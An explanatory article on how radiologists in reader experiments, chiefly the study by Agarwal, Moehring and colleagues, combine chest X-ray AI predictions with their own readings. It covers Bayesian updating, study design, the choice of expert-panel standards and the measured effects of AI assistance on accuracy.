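# Radiologists' underweighting of AI predictions in diagnostic experiments

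## What it means to underweight an AI's prediction

Many radiologists now diagnose disease from X-rays and other medical images with the help of software that estimates, from the same image, the probability that the patient has a given condition. A radiologist underweights this estimate when they change their own diagnosis less than they should in response to it. Probability theory specifies how much a person should revise an existing opinion given new evidence, so researchers can compare the correct revision with the one radiologists actually make.

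*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2023) describes the best-documented case, an experiment in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays. The AI's predictions were more accurate than those of 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing them did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, whereas seeing the patient's clinical history (the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results) did. The team modelled how the radiologists revised their estimates and found two errors. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image. Underweighting therefore does not account for the whole result.

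### The radiologist, the classifier and the reader study

*CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) describes the chest X-ray as the most common imaging examination in the world. A treating doctor orders one, and the radiologist reports which conditions are present. Often the image alone isn't enough to tell. A pale patch on the lung can be fluid, pus or blood, and Agarwal and colleagues point out that if the patient has a persistent cough, the patch is probably pus from pneumonia, while without a cough cancer becomes more likely. The referring doctor's notes vary a lot in how much they help. One note in their experiment consists of the word "Trauma", while another gives the patient's age, a stomach disorder, the day's symptoms and a list of specific suspicions.

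An image classifier is a program that takes an image and outputs a probability for each of several categories. The main experiment used CheXpert, a 2019 academic model that a Stanford team trained on 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients. It takes only the X-ray as input and outputs fourteen probabilities, for items such as an enlarged heart or a fracture. These need not add up to 100%, since a patient can have several conditions or none. In two examples from Irvin and colleagues, the model gave one patient a probability of 0.936 for fluid around the lungs and another a probability of 0.824 for fluid inside them. The second patient did have the condition, although two radiologists had judged it absent or unlikely.

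AI software is now common in radiology. According to Knowable Magazine, about three-quarters of the 1,400 AI-enabled devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared by early 2026 were for radiology. In 2016, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton forecast that computers would replace radiologists within five years. The number of radiologists has kept growing, which leaves the question of how well they and computers work together.

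Researchers study underweighting with reader studies, in which radiologists diagnose real cases, usually from past patients, and researchers score the answers. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so researchers often score answers by their agreement with a panel of experts, whose answer is the diagnostic standard. An unaided reader diagnoses without seeing the AI's prediction, and an assisted reader sees it before giving a diagnosis. "AI alone" means that the prediction serves as the diagnosis, without a radiologist.

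In a small study of 500 cases, Irvin and colleagues compared an AI alone with three radiologists, using the majority vote of five other radiologists as the standard. The AI did better than all three at detecting an enlarged heart and fluid in or around the lungs, and worse than all three at detecting a partly collapsed lung. The radiologists did not see the AI's output before deciding, so the study could not show how radiologists use its predictions. A study of that question also needs radiologists who see the predictions before they decide.

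### Probability, odds and the strength of evidence

The odds of a disease are the probability that it is present divided by the probability that it is absent. A 20% probability means odds of 20 to 80, or 1 to 4.

Before any examination, the best estimate of the probability that a patient has a condition is the base rate, the share of patients in the relevant group who have it. *Likelihood ratios*, a tutorial for clinicians, gives the example of primary open-angle glaucoma, which affects about 2.5% of people over 40 in south India. That is the right starting probability for anyone over 40 who visits a general eye clinic there.

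Evidence then shifts the odds, and its strength is the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the evidence is if the disease is present than if it is absent. *Diagnostic tests performance indices*, a 2025 overview, works through a test whose positive result has a likelihood ratio of 10.3. The rule for using such a number is Bayes' formula, and it is a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

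"Prior" means before the evidence and "posterior" means after it. If the glaucoma patient had a positive result of that strength, the prior odds of 1 to 39 would become posterior odds of 10.3 to 39, or a probability of about 21%. The disease would still be improbable despite the strong evidence, because so few people had it to begin with.

Statisticians often work with log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, because they can then update on evidence by adding instead of multiplying. On this scale, 50% is 0, 20% is −1.39 and 80% is +1.39. A given piece of evidence should add the same amount whatever probability the radiologist started with. The weight a radiologist gives the evidence is the fraction of that amount they actually add.

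An AI's probabilities can be judged separately on calibration and ranking. They are well calibrated if they match actual frequencies, so that of 100 cases given a probability of 80%, about 80 have the disease. The radiologists in the main experiment had to answer a question on calibration before they could start. AUC ("area under the curve") measures ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen diseased case gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen healthy one, with 0.5 for guesswork and 1 for perfect ranking. Irvin and colleagues report an AUC of 0.97 for fluid around the lungs.

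A model can be well calibrated without discriminating between patients, or discriminate well while being poorly calibrated. Halving every probability from a well-calibrated model leaves its AUC unchanged but makes the probabilities half what they should be. A model that outputs the base rate for every patient is perfectly calibrated, but its output gives no information about which patients are more likely to have the disease.

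### From 20% to 60%: an invented example

A radiologist looks at an X-ray and puts the probability of disease at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. The AI's prediction then adds evidence with a likelihood ratio of 6. We assume that this evidence is independent of the radiologist's own, in the sense that once we know whether the patient is ill, the radiologist's opinion doesn't help us predict the AI's output. The odds then become 6 to 4, or a probability of 60%. This is the Bayesian benchmark, the probability a radiologist would report after combining both sources correctly. A radiologist who reports 30% has underweighted the AI's prediction.

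The AI's evidence should shift the reader's log-odds by 1.79, but going from 20% to 30% shifts them by only 0.54. The reader therefore gave the evidence a weight of about 0.3, where 1 is correct. If the same reader gave their own reading its full weight, this is automation neglect, which means giving the AI's evidence less weight than one's own, relative to the benchmark. The opposite error is automation bias. A reader who jumped to 75% in this case would show automation bias, with a weight of about 1.4.

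Radiologists see the AI's prediction as a probability, however, not a likelihood ratio, and its strength as evidence depends on the base rate. Suppose that one patient in seven has the condition, close to the 14.7% in the main experiment. The base-rate odds are then 1 to 6. A calibrated prediction of 50% means odds of 1 to 1, which are six times as high, so its likelihood ratio is 6. A radiologist whose own estimate is 20% should therefore move to 60% after seeing the prediction, which is higher than either number.

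The 20% and 50% estimates are both above the base rate, so each is evidence for the disease. If they are independent, the combined probability should be higher than either one. A reader who averages them and reports 35% has underweighted the AI, even though they may well feel that they have taken it seriously.

All of this assumes independence, which is doubtful in radiology because the radiologist and the AI work from the same image. If both base their opinions on the same shadow on the lung, the radiologist's 20% already includes part of the AI's evidence. Suppose the rest has a likelihood ratio of only 2. The correct answer is then 33%, and the radiologist who reported 30% was nearly right. Judging whether a radiologist moved too little therefore requires working out how much the prediction adds to what that radiologist already knew. A radiologist who ignores the overlap and multiplies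 the odds by 6 anyway commits signal dependence neglect, the other error in the main experiment.

### Why information cannot hurt on average, if the reader uses it correctly

True information can do harm in a single case. *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* (Pettigrew, 2024) gives an example. You think sun, wind and rain are equally likely. Staying in is worth 8 to you, while going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, an average of 7, so you stay in. Then you learn, correctly, that it is not raining. Going out is now worth 10 on average, so you go out. It turns out to be windy, and you get 6 instead of the 8 you would have had without the information.

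Seeing an AI's prediction cannot make the decisions of someone who reasons correctly worse, averaged over everything they might learn from it. Philosophers call this result the Value of Information Theorem. Pettigrew traces the first published proof to Janina Hosiasson in 1931, although most people cite a 1967 paper by I. J. Good. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) explains that a decision-maker can always ignore a signal. Since ignoring the AI's prediction is one way of using it, the best way of using it can be no worse than ignoring it.

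The invented example, extended to 100 patients, shows the effect of averaging. The radiologist gives each patient a 20% probability of disease, and we assume this is accurate, so 20 of them are ill. To simplify the arithmetic, the AI either flags a patient or does not. It flags 12 of the 20 ill patients (60%) and 8 of the 80 healthy ones (10%), a likelihood ratio of 6. Of the 20 flagged patients, 12 are ill, which matches the earlier 60% probability of disease. If a missed disease loses 2 points and a needless follow-up loses 1, follow-up is worthwhile whenever the probability of disease is above one third.

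| Reader | Probability if flagged | Probability if not flagged | Needless follow-ups | Missed diseases | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 20% | 20% | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| Assisted, combines correctly | 60% | 10% | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| Assisted, underweights the AI | 30% | 16% | 0 | 20 | 40 |

The reader who weights the AI's prediction correctly does worse on eight healthy patients, who now get an unnecessary follow-up, and better on twelve ill ones. The underweighting reader shifts every estimate in the right direction, but none crosses the threshold, so no decisions change. Amin and colleagues define the benefit of AI assistance as the value of what the AI adds to the human's knowledge, minus a penalty for using it badly. For the underweighting reader, both are 16 points, so there is no net benefit.

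So if the AI's predictions contain information that the radiologists lacked, and the radiologists' average accuracy still does not rise, then, chance aside, something went wrong in how they combined the predictions with their own information. Reader studies usually score accuracy rather than costs, but this matters little because Pettigrew also presents Graham Oddie's version of the theorem, which applies to the accuracy of a person's probabilities.

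The theorem assumes that the information is free, but reading a prediction takes at least some attention. More seriously, its guarantee holds only as judged by the reader's own prior probabilities. Someone with a false idea of how reliable the AI is can apply Bayes' formula correctly and still lose accuracy. For this reason, Agarwal and colleagues take no position on whether their radiologists reasoned badly or reasoned well from false beliefs about the AI.

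Underweighting an AI's prediction wastes information, but it cannot by itself make a reader do worse on average than they would unaided. Agarwal and colleagues prove that a reader who gives their own reading its proper weight, allows for the overlap and only underweights the AI can expect to do at least as well with the prediction as without it. Amin and colleagues show that a different mistake, counting shared evidence twice, is enough to make a reader do worse. If, in the example of the 100 patients, the same shadow is the only reason both for the radiologist's 20% estimate and for the AI's flag on every patient, the flags add no information and 20 patients are ill, as before. A reader who multiplies the odds by 6 estimates a 60% chance of disease for all 100 and sends them all for follow-up. This catches every case, but 80 healthy patients have a needless follow-up, and the total loss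 doubles from 40 to 80.

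## Designing the experiment and choosing a standard of correctness

To find out whether radiologists underweight an AI's prediction, a researcher has to know what a radiologist would conclude without the prediction, what the same radiologist concludes with it, and what the correct answer is. An experiment can provide the first two, but hospital records can't, because they rarely contain more than one reading of an X-ray. The correct answer is harder to get, and for most chest conditions the researcher has to choose a substitute.

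### What readers see and what they report

Agarwal and colleagues independently varied whether readers saw the AI's predictions and whether they saw the clinical history. Every reader saw the X-ray. This gave four settings: the X-ray alone, with the clinical history, with the AI's predictions, and with both. In the two larger of the experiment's three designs, they randomized which cases each reader saw in which setting, so the cases with AI predictions were no easier or harder on average than those without.

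The AI isn't given the patient's clinical history, so the amount by which the history improves radiologists' diagnoses indicates how much useful information they can have that the AI lacks. The history also helps interpret the results for AI. If radiologists do no better with the AI, perhaps they weren't trying, or perhaps the scoring was too crude to register any improvement. The same radiologists did better with clinical history under the same scoring, which counts against both explanations.

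The cases came from 324 past patients at Stanford. The team started with 500 patients who had no earlier X-ray on file, then excluded children and poor-quality images. None of these X-rays were in the AI's training data. Because the cases were in the past, a bad prediction that misled a radiologist could not harm a patient, but the radiologists also knew that nobody's treatment depended on their answers.

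Designers of reader studies can add diseased cases, a practice called enrichment. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024), which covers 140 of the 227 radiologists, reports that the team did not do this. Enrichment would have raised the base rate, which affects how strong the AI's prediction is as evidence. Without it, rare conditions hardly appear. Readers could report 104 findings, and the average finding was present in 1.3% of patients, or about four of the 324. The main analysis uses two broad categories that the team had named beforehand in a public plan: airspace opacity (pale patches in the lungs) and cardiomediastinal abnormality (something wrong with the heart or the centre of the chest).

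In the settings with AI, the reader saw fifteen CheXpert probabilities at once, each on a scale from 0 to 100. CheXpert makes a single prediction for fractures, which the team used for both ribs and shoulders. Yu and colleagues note that showing all fifteen together makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one. They also note that the AI's real predictions may be worse for particular kinds of patient, so comparing good predictions with bad ones also means comparing different patients. A researcher could avoid this problem by inventing predictions and showing one reader 20% and another 70% for the same X-ray, but the probabilities would no longer be calibrated, and readers would be right to distrust them.

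For each finding, the reader moved a slider to their estimate of the probability that it was present. The slider had six labelled zones, running from "highly unlikely" (below 10%) to "highly likely" (90% and above). The labels come from the vocabulary of radiology reports, but "very unlikely" covers 10% to 30%, and many people would use that phrase only for lower probabilities.

The Bayesian benchmark is a probability, so the readers' answers need to be probabilities too. If readers could only answer yes or no, one whose estimate rose from 20% to 30% would look the same as one who ignored the AI. In *Effects of a comprehensive brain computed tomography deep learning model*, 32 radiologists rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. Such ratings can show whether the AI helps readers rank cases, but not whether a reader revised an estimate far enough, because a step from 3 to 4 has no definite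 size in log-odds.

To spare radiologists from setting 104 sliders for every patient, the team arranged the findings in a tree with eight broad categories at the top. If a radiologist put a category below 10%, the program set everything beneath it to zero.

Where relevant, readers also said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Radiologists don't usually decide this, so the team asked them to answer as if they were the treating doctor. Together, a reader's probability and recommendation show how they weigh a missed disease against a false alarm. A reader who starts recommending follow-up at a 20% probability of disease, or odds of 1 to 4, treats a missed disease as four times as bad as a needless follow-up.

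### Whether to show the same case twice

Radiologists differ greatly in skill. If one group reads with the AI and another without, these differences can hide the AI's effect unless both groups are very large. Large groups are expensive, since the team paid recruiting companies between $7.50 and $13 per reading. Each radiologist therefore read both with and without the AI, so the team could compare the same person's readings under both conditions.

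Nature Portfolio's *Reporting Summary* (2024), a form that accompanies the article by Yu and colleagues, describes how the team decided how many readings to collect. In a pilot, five radiologists read ten cases in each setting, and their accuracy on airspace opacity was 1.5 percentage points higher with the AI. The researchers then simulated experiments of various sizes by drawing at random from the pilot data, and counted how often each size detected the effect. To detect it 80% of the time, with a 1% risk of a false alarm if there was no effect, they needed at least 4,000 readings. They collected 20,960, which is a comfortable margin, although a pilot with five readers gives only a rough estimate of the effect.

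Deciding whether a reader should see each case once or several times is harder. The team ran three designs, each with a different weakness.

| Design | Readers | Cases per reader | How often a reader saw each case | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 159 | 60 | Once | No reader judges the same case with and without the AI |
| 2 | 33 | 60 | Four times, once in each setting, at least two weeks apart | Readers may remember the case |
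| 3 | 35 | 50 | Twice, first without the AI and then with it | The second reading also gives the reader a second look |

In design 1, each reader went through four sets of fifteen cases, one set per setting, in one of the 24 possible orders, chosen at random. Nobody saw a case twice, so memory of a case can't distort the results. Readers may tire or get used to the task, but the random order spreads these effects evenly over the settings. The researchers can also use only the first set, comparing readers who began with the AI with readers who began without it. The design is good for measuring average accuracy but poor for measuring how much the AI changes a reader's estimate for a given case, since a reader who reports 30% with the AI might have said 20% or 40% without it.

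Design 2 fills that gap by having each reader assess the same sixty patients in four sessions. Each session had fifteen patients in each setting, and the patients switched settings between sessions. Each reader therefore gave four opinions on every patient, two with the AI and two without.

A reader who remembers the AI's prediction from an earlier session is no longer really unaided. The team checked for this in the second session and found that readers' estimates were closer to the AI's prediction when it was on the screen, but that having seen it in the first session made no such difference. This is a good check, and it would also catch readers who had forgotten the AI's prediction but remembered their own answer, because answers given with the AI's help are closer to its prediction on average. It doesn't cover memories of the clinical history, where a detail such as an unwitnessed fall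 may be easier to remember than a percentage.

In design 3, readers went through fifty cases without the AI and then the same fifty with it, and they had the clinical history for the same half both times. Remembering the first round isn't a problem, because readers were supposed to have the same information in the second. But a second look might improve a diagnosis by itself, and this design can't separate that from the effect of the AI. Readers might also be reluctant to change an answer they had already given, which would look like underweighting. Agarwal and colleagues rely here on the other two designs, in which readers got faster with practice but not more accurate. Practice therefore probably doesn't explain the results of design 3, though reluctance to revise a recent answer could still play a part.

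Other studies have accepted only one of these weaknesses. In *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, three radiologists read fifty X-rays with and without AI, with no fixed gap between the two readings. Either reading was equally likely to come first, which stops memory from favouring either condition. But readers who remember their first answer may repeat it, which makes the AI's effect look smaller than it is. The 32 radiologists in the brain-scan study read all 2,848 scans unaided, took a break, trained to use the AI and then read them all again with it. The break reduces the effect of memory, but any benefit from practice looks like a benefit from the AI.

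### Who the readers were and what they knew about the AI

The readers in designs 1 and 3 came from teleradiology companies, which read images remotely for US hospitals and employ radiologists in the US and abroad. Design 2 needed readers who would stay for months, so the team worked with VinMec, a healthcare system in Vietnam, whose staff radiologists took part without payment. VinMec was developing its own AI and wanted to be credited when the data were published. About 14% of all readers were based in the US, and about 60% had used radiology AI tools before.

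All the readers in design 2 came from VinMec, so the experiment can't separate the effect of that design from the effect of those readers. This matters most for estimating how much weight readers gave the AI, which requires the same reader to judge the same case with and without the AI's prediction. Of the 5,710 such pairs of readings, 3,960 (69%) came from the 33 radiologists at VinMec. Agarwal and colleagues report that these radiologists performed very similarly to the others.

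The published descriptions differ on how experienced the readers were. Moehring, Kutwal and colleagues (2025), in *A Dataset for Understanding Radiologist-Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, report an average of 22 years and a US-based share of 17%. Nature Portfolio reports an average of 9.6 years for 136 of the same radiologists. If both were right, the other 91 would average about 40 years of experience, so at least one figure is probably wrong.

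Comparing the readers with radiologists at work is more useful. Each patient already had a report from the Stanford radiologist who first read the X-ray. The team used a program to turn these reports into yes-or-no answers, and compared them with the answers of readers who had the clinical history but not the AI predictions. On the two main categories, each group disagreed with the diagnostic standard 19.4% of the time, which suggests that the readers' skill and effort were similar to those of radiologists at work.

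Across all the findings for which the AI makes predictions, the readers in the experiment disagreed with the standard 8.6% of the time. The original radiologists disagreed 9.0% of the time if the team counts hedged findings in their reports as present, but only 6.5% of the time if it counts them as absent, which would make the experiment's readers somewhat worse.

Before they started, readers learned that the AI used only the X-ray, saw a chart of its accuracy for each finding, and read that it had performed at or near expert level in earlier research. They also looked at fifty randomly chosen X-rays with the AI's predictions. The instructions describe these examples as a way to learn how accurate the AI is, but they don't mention correct diagnoses, without which a reader who disagreed with the AI couldn't tell which was right.

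Readers then had to answer eight true-or-false questions correctly, including whether the AI used the clinical history and whether two patients with the same probability of disease should always get the same follow-up decision. This was a weak test, since anyone who got a question wrong then knew the answer. None of the questions covered how to combine the AI's prediction with one's own reading or how to account for the overlap between them. The readers had at least encountered what an 80% prediction means, but the team had not taught them how to use one. If it had, the experiment would have measured the effect of the teaching.

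### Paying for accuracy

In designs 1 and 3, the team offered some readers, chosen at random, a $120 gift card for accurate answers. A reader wins the card if a randomly drawn number is larger than their average squared error over all patients and findings. The error for each finding is the gap between the reader's probability and the correct answer (1 if the finding is present, 0 if absent).

Scoring reports by squared error gives readers an incentive to state the probability they actually believe. For a reader who believes that a finding has a 30% chance of being present, reporting 30% gives an expected squared error of 0.21, while reporting 0% gives 0.30 and reporting 50% gives 0.25. The experiment uses a random draw because people differ in how much they dislike risk. With a single fixed prize, readers can affect only their chance of winning it, so they have the same reason to be honest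 whatever their attitude to risk.

The instructions did not give the exact rule, but readers could ask for it. According to the instructions, the gift card would go to readers whose answers were "close to the average response of an independent group of radiologists" for each case, and readers would have the best chance of winning if they gave their best estimate of the probability that the finding was present.

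These two statements can conflict. Suppose a reader is sure that the independent group would give an X-ray an average of 40%. According to the description, the reader should report 40%. But under the actual rule, an average of 40% counts as "absent", so the reader should report close to 0%. The description could therefore encourage readers to hedge.

The description could also encourage radiologists to discount the AI. A radiologist who takes it literally will try to guess what other radiologists would say, and may assume that they did not have the AI. If the AI gives 70% for a faint patch that most colleagues would pass over, it is safer to side with the colleagues, which would look like underweighting in the data.

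A reader who thought it through would still have used the AI, because it predicted the experts' answers better than most readers did. The wording also can't explain the VinMec radiologists' behavior, since nobody offered them a bonus. Agarwal and colleagues found that the bonus had no significant effect on the other readers' accuracy. It would be safer to tell readers that the bonus rewards accuracy, without mentioning the other radiologists, although this would be less candid about what counts as accurate.

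### Why a panel of experts sets the standard

Agarwal and colleagues cite an enlarged heart as an example of a chest condition with no routine definitive test. Only imaging, chest surgery or an autopsy can establish it.

Even when a definitive test exists, doctors order it only for some patients, and they choose those patients partly on the basis of the radiologist's report. This is called the selective labels problem. Suppose ten of 100 patients have a tumour, and the radiologist flags eight patients, six of whom have one. If the hospital sends only those eight for a more detailed scan, its records will contain six confirmed tumours and two false alarms, but not the four tumours the radiologist missed, so the radiologist will appear never to miss a tumour. An AI that flagged the other four patients would not be credited with finding their tumours, because nobody scanned them. Statistical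 methods can correct for this when estimating an average over many patients, but a reader study needs an answer for each patient.

The team therefore asked five chest specialists at Mount Sinai Hospital, each with at least ten years of experience, to read all 324 cases using the X-ray and the clinical history. Because they read every case, the selective labels problem doesn't arise. For each finding, the team averaged the five specialists' probability estimates and counted the finding as present if the average was above 50%.

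Averaging the experts' probabilities before applying the cut-off takes account of how sure each expert is, so it can give a different answer from the majority vote that Irvin and colleagues used when they tested CheXpert. Suppose two experts put the probability of a finding at 90%, two at 40% and one at 30%. Three of the five think the finding is probably absent, but the average is 58%, so it counts as present.

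The cut-off then discards some of that information, because 51% and 99% both become "present". For about 30% of the judgments on the two main categories, the five answers aren't enough to tell with statistical confidence whether the average belongs above or below 50%. Yu and colleagues avoid the problem in their main analysis by scoring readers against the average itself.

Experts can also settle their differences by talking. *A deep-learning-based framework for identifying and localizing multiple abnormalities and assessing cardiomegaly* describes how six radiologists labelled 8,000 X-rays together and discussed any conflicts. For later X-rays, an AI proposed the labels and radiologists corrected them. Discussion can clear up oversights, but it also lets a confident colleague sway the others. Starting from an AI's labels would be a bad idea in a study of AI assistance, because any AI mistake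 the radiologists failed to correct could count in the AI's favour.

### Whether a human panel favours human readers

When a panel of radiologists sets the standard of correctness, that standard is limited to what radiologists can recognise. If the AI detects a faint sign of disease that the panel overlooks, its correct prediction counts as an error, and readers who trust it have lower measured accuracy than readers who underweight it.

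A panel of five experts can't correct mistakes that they all make. Suppose each expert misses one diseased patient in ten. If their mistakes are independent, a majority will miss a given diseased patient less than 1% of the time. But if they all miss the same patients, because the sign is too faint for the human eye, the panel also misses one in ten.

The panel also saw the clinical history, which the AI did not. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that this puts the AI at a disadvantage. It may also exaggerate the benefit of the history. If a note mentioning pneumonia inclines radiologists to see pneumonia whether or not it is there, readers who see the note will agree more often with experts who saw the same note, and the history will appear to improve accuracy even when it misleads everyone. The choice of standard could therefore explain part of the difference between the history, which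 helped, and the AI, which did not. The benefit of the history disappears when the team scores readers against other readers who saw only the X-ray, although that standard has the opposite bias.

The panel may favour the AI in another way. Irvin and colleagues trained CheXpert on labels that a program had extracted from the reports of radiologists at Stanford. To some extent, the AI therefore predicts what a radiologist would write, and it may have learned radiologists' systematic errors. When the panel makes the same mistake as the AI, the AI's answer counts as correct. It is hard to say which of these biases is larger.

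Agarwal and colleagues respond partly by limiting their claim. In the August 2026 version of their paper, they define accuracy as agreement with the diagnostic standard rather than with the truth. In the November 2025 version, they had conceded only that the standard might not capture the truth perfectly. They also argue that patients would probably benefit if diagnoses came closer to the combined opinion of several experienced specialists, and they note that the US Food and Drug Administration often uses similar standards to evaluate medical AI. Finally, they cite a theoretical result that the average of several experts' probabilities is highly informative, even if the experts differ in skill and their errors are correlated, provided that each expert is as likely to err too high as too low.

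The theoretical result doesn't resolve the objection, because experts who share a blind spot all err in the same direction. The argument about patients is more persuasive. Most mistakes in reading X-rays are probably not ones that every specialist would make, and a radiologist who agreed more often with five specialists would usually be a better radiologist. But this argument supports only the narrower conclusion that the AI did not bring radiologists closer to expert opinion on average, and it leaves open whether the AI brought them closer to the truth.

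The team also tried other standards, such as a cut-off of 30% and the average answer of the other readers in the experiment, and found no large average benefit from the AI with any of them. But all of these standards come from radiologists, so they can't be used to detect a mistake that radiologists share. To look for such mistakes, designers could add some patients whose diagnosis a later scan or operation had confirmed, though those patients aren't typical.

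Researchers who distrust the panel can also build their own standard, because Moehring and colleagues have published the experiment's data as Collab-CXR. The dataset contains every reader's probabilities, the AI's predictions, the five experts' separate answers, and a log of each click, zoom and slider movement. Stanford provides the X-rays and clinical histories to anyone who accepts its terms of use.

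## Measuring what the AI's predictions changed

An AI can only help radiologists if its predictions contain information that their own readings lack, so we should start with how accurate the AI was by itself. Whether its predictions made the radiologists more accurate is a separate question, and the answer depends partly on how we measure accuracy.

### The AI against unaided readers

On the two main findings, the AI had an AUC of 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. For this comparison, Agarwal and colleagues used readings that the radiologists made without seeing the AI's predictions. The radiologists had the clinical history as well as the X-ray, but the AI did not have the history.

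To estimate how well someone could do with both sources, the team also fitted a logistic regression that combines a radiologist's unaided estimate and the AI's prediction into a single probability. Its AUC was 0.88, higher than that of 86% of the radiologists. This is only modestly better than the AI alone, but it suggests that the radiologists had useful information that the AI lacked. The regression gives every radiologist's estimate the same weight, so one that gave more weight to the better radiologists might do better still.

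Luck has a large effect on a single reader's AUC. In design 1, each radiologist read fifteen cases with the history and without the AI. With two findings per case, that makes thirty judgments, and at a base rate of 14.7% only four or five are positive. Three radiologists scored below 0.5, worse than guessing, which the team attributes to small samples. The team therefore adjusted each reader's score towards the average of all readers. Without this adjustment, some ordinary readers would appear to beat the AI by luck.

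Agarwal and colleagues compare assisted readers with the AI by average error (the gap between the stated probability and the panel's answer) instead of AUC. The AI alone had a smaller error than assisted readers when its prediction was below 20%. Radiologists did better than the AI when its prediction was uncertain. There were too few cases above 80% to tell which did better. The result for uncertain predictions is partly arithmetic, because a prediction of 50% has an error of 0.5 whether or not the patient is ill.

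### How the ranking depends on the condition and the standard

How well the AI does against unaided readers varies a lot between conditions. It beat 89% of them on atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung), but only 43% on pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall) and 42% on edema (fluid in the lungs). Irvin and colleagues found almost the reverse when they tested CheXpert, which lost to all three radiologists on atelectasis and beat all three on edema. The two studies used different patients, readers and standards, so neither is enough to show which conditions the AI is good at.

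Rare conditions are a particular problem because a reader who sees a single pneumothorax among fifteen cases and gives it the highest probability has a perfect AUC of 1, which no AI can exceed. Some of the AI's low rankings may reflect how few diseased cases each reader saw. Small samples might also explain why the AI beat 69% of readers on each of the two main findings separately, but 78% when the team pooled the two findings.

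The choice of diagnostic standard matters at least as much. The table shows the AI's ranking under each standard and the average change in readers' error when they saw the X-ray with either the AI's predictions or the clinical history, but not both. A minus sign means that error fell. The standard errors, which indicate how much each estimated change could vary by chance, are 0.003 or 0.004.

| Diagnostic standard | Unaided readers the AI beat | Change in error with the AI | Change in error with the history |
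|---|---|---|---|
| Panel's average above 50% (main analysis) | 78% | +0.003 | −0.009 |
| Panel's average above 30% | 78% | −0.001 | −0.011 |
| Main standard, clear cases only | 61% | +0.007 | −0.004 |
| Panel's average itself, no cut-off | – | −0.006 | −0.007 |
| Other readers who had the history | 43% | +0.008 | −0.014 |
| Other readers who had only the X-ray | 48% | +0.019 | +0.003 |

The AI drops to slightly below the middle of the ranking when the standard is the answers of the other readers in the experiment. Those answers agree with the panel's on about 89% of judgments, but only 14.7% of the panel's answers are positive, compared with 11.0% of the answers from readers who had the history. Together, these figures imply that the readers as a group rejected about half of the findings that the panel considered present.

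The panel is probably the better judge, because all its members are chest specialists, whereas only about a quarter of the readers Yu and colleagues surveyed specialised in the chest. A standard built from the readers' own opinions also favours any habits they share, which puts the AI at a disadvantage. Agarwal and colleagues reasonably conclude that the AI's lead is stable across the three designs and most of the standards, but the exceptions are the two standards that don't come from the panel. The AI was better than most of these radiologists at predicting what five specialists would conclude, but it is less certain that it was better at diagnosis.

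### What changed on average

The radiologists took the AI's predictions into account. Without the predictions, their estimates differed from the AI's by 21 percentage points on average, and seeing the predictions reduced this gap by about 18%. This reduction doesn't measure how much weight they gave the AI, because a correct revision can go past the AI's number, as it did in the invented example.

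Radiologists' error averaged 0.226 when they had only the X-ray, and adding the AI's predictions hardly changed it. The estimated increase was 0.003, with a standard error of 0.004. The 95% confidence interval runs from a decrease of about 0.005 to an increase of about 0.011, so the experiment was precise enough to rule out an improvement of much more than 2%. The clinical history reduced error by 0.009, or 4%. Radiologists also took about six seconds longer with the AI, an increase of roughly 4%.

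The finding that the AI brought no large benefit is more robust than the finding that the clinical history helped more. When the team scored readers against the panel's average probability instead of a yes-or-no version of it, the AI and the history reduced error by almost the same amount (0.006 and 0.007). In another check, the team first converted the readers' probabilities into how often disease was actually present. The benefit of the history then fell to 0.002, which could easily be chance, and the effect of the AI was zero.

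The least favourable result for the AI is an increase in error of 0.019, which is nearly five times its standard error and so unlikely to be due to chance. But this error is measured against the opinion of unaided readers who saw only the X-ray. A reader who moves towards the AI's prediction will often move away from that opinion, even when the AI is right.

Other measures of the same experiment are more favourable to the AI. In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) converted probabilities into yes-or-no answers, counting anything above 50% as a yes, for all 227 radiologists and all fifteen findings with AI predictions. Accuracy rose from 90.09% without the AI to 90.61% with it, which eliminated about one error in nineteen. Such a rise can happen without any change in average probability error. For a healthy patient, a radiologist who moves from 55% to 45% corrects a wrong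 answer, while one who moves from 5% to 15% adds the same amount of probability error that the first removed, but still gives the right answer.

However, yes-or-no accuracy is a poor measure when disease is rare. By the panel's standard, only about 6% of these judgments are positive, so someone who answered "absent" every time would be right about 94% of the time. They would be more accurate than the radiologists were with or without the AI, but would miss every patient who was ill.

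The evidence that the AI helped readers rank cases is stronger. Yu and colleagues sorted their 140 readers into five groups by unaided AUC, again calculated across fifteen findings. The AI raised AUC by 0.02 to 0.07 in the top three groups, more than chance would explain, but the results for the other two groups were too imprecise to interpret. They also estimate that the AI increased the share of diseased cases that readers caught by 1.9 to 11.8 percentage points, depending on the reader. Some of the gain in AUC may come only from readers learning which findings are common, because this AUC compares cases across findings as well as within them.

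If readers ranked cases better but their probabilities were no closer to the truth, the AI may have helped them distinguish patients with a finding from those without it, while making their estimates too high or too low overall. The comparison isn't exact, because the ranking results cover more findings and fewer readers, but the pattern is a reason to check whether the AI's own probabilities were too high or too low overall.

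### Gains and losses that cancel out

The average effect was almost zero, but it varied widely between cases. AI assistance reduced readers' errors when the AI confidently predicted that disease was absent, putting its probability below 20%. When the prediction was uncertain, with a probability between 20% and 60%, assistance increased their errors and led to more wrong follow-up decisions. Assistance also seems to have reduced errors between 60% and 80%, but there were too few cases to be sure.

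Yu and colleagues instead grouped the AI's predictions by how far each one was from the panel's average, measuring error on a scale from 0 to 100. In about 82% of judgments, the prediction was within 20 points of the average and reduced readers' error by 0.7 points. Predictions that were 20 to 40 points off increased readers' error by 1.5 points, and the few that were more than 80 points off increased it by 16.8 points. The average effect was close to zero because the small reductions were more common than the larger increases.

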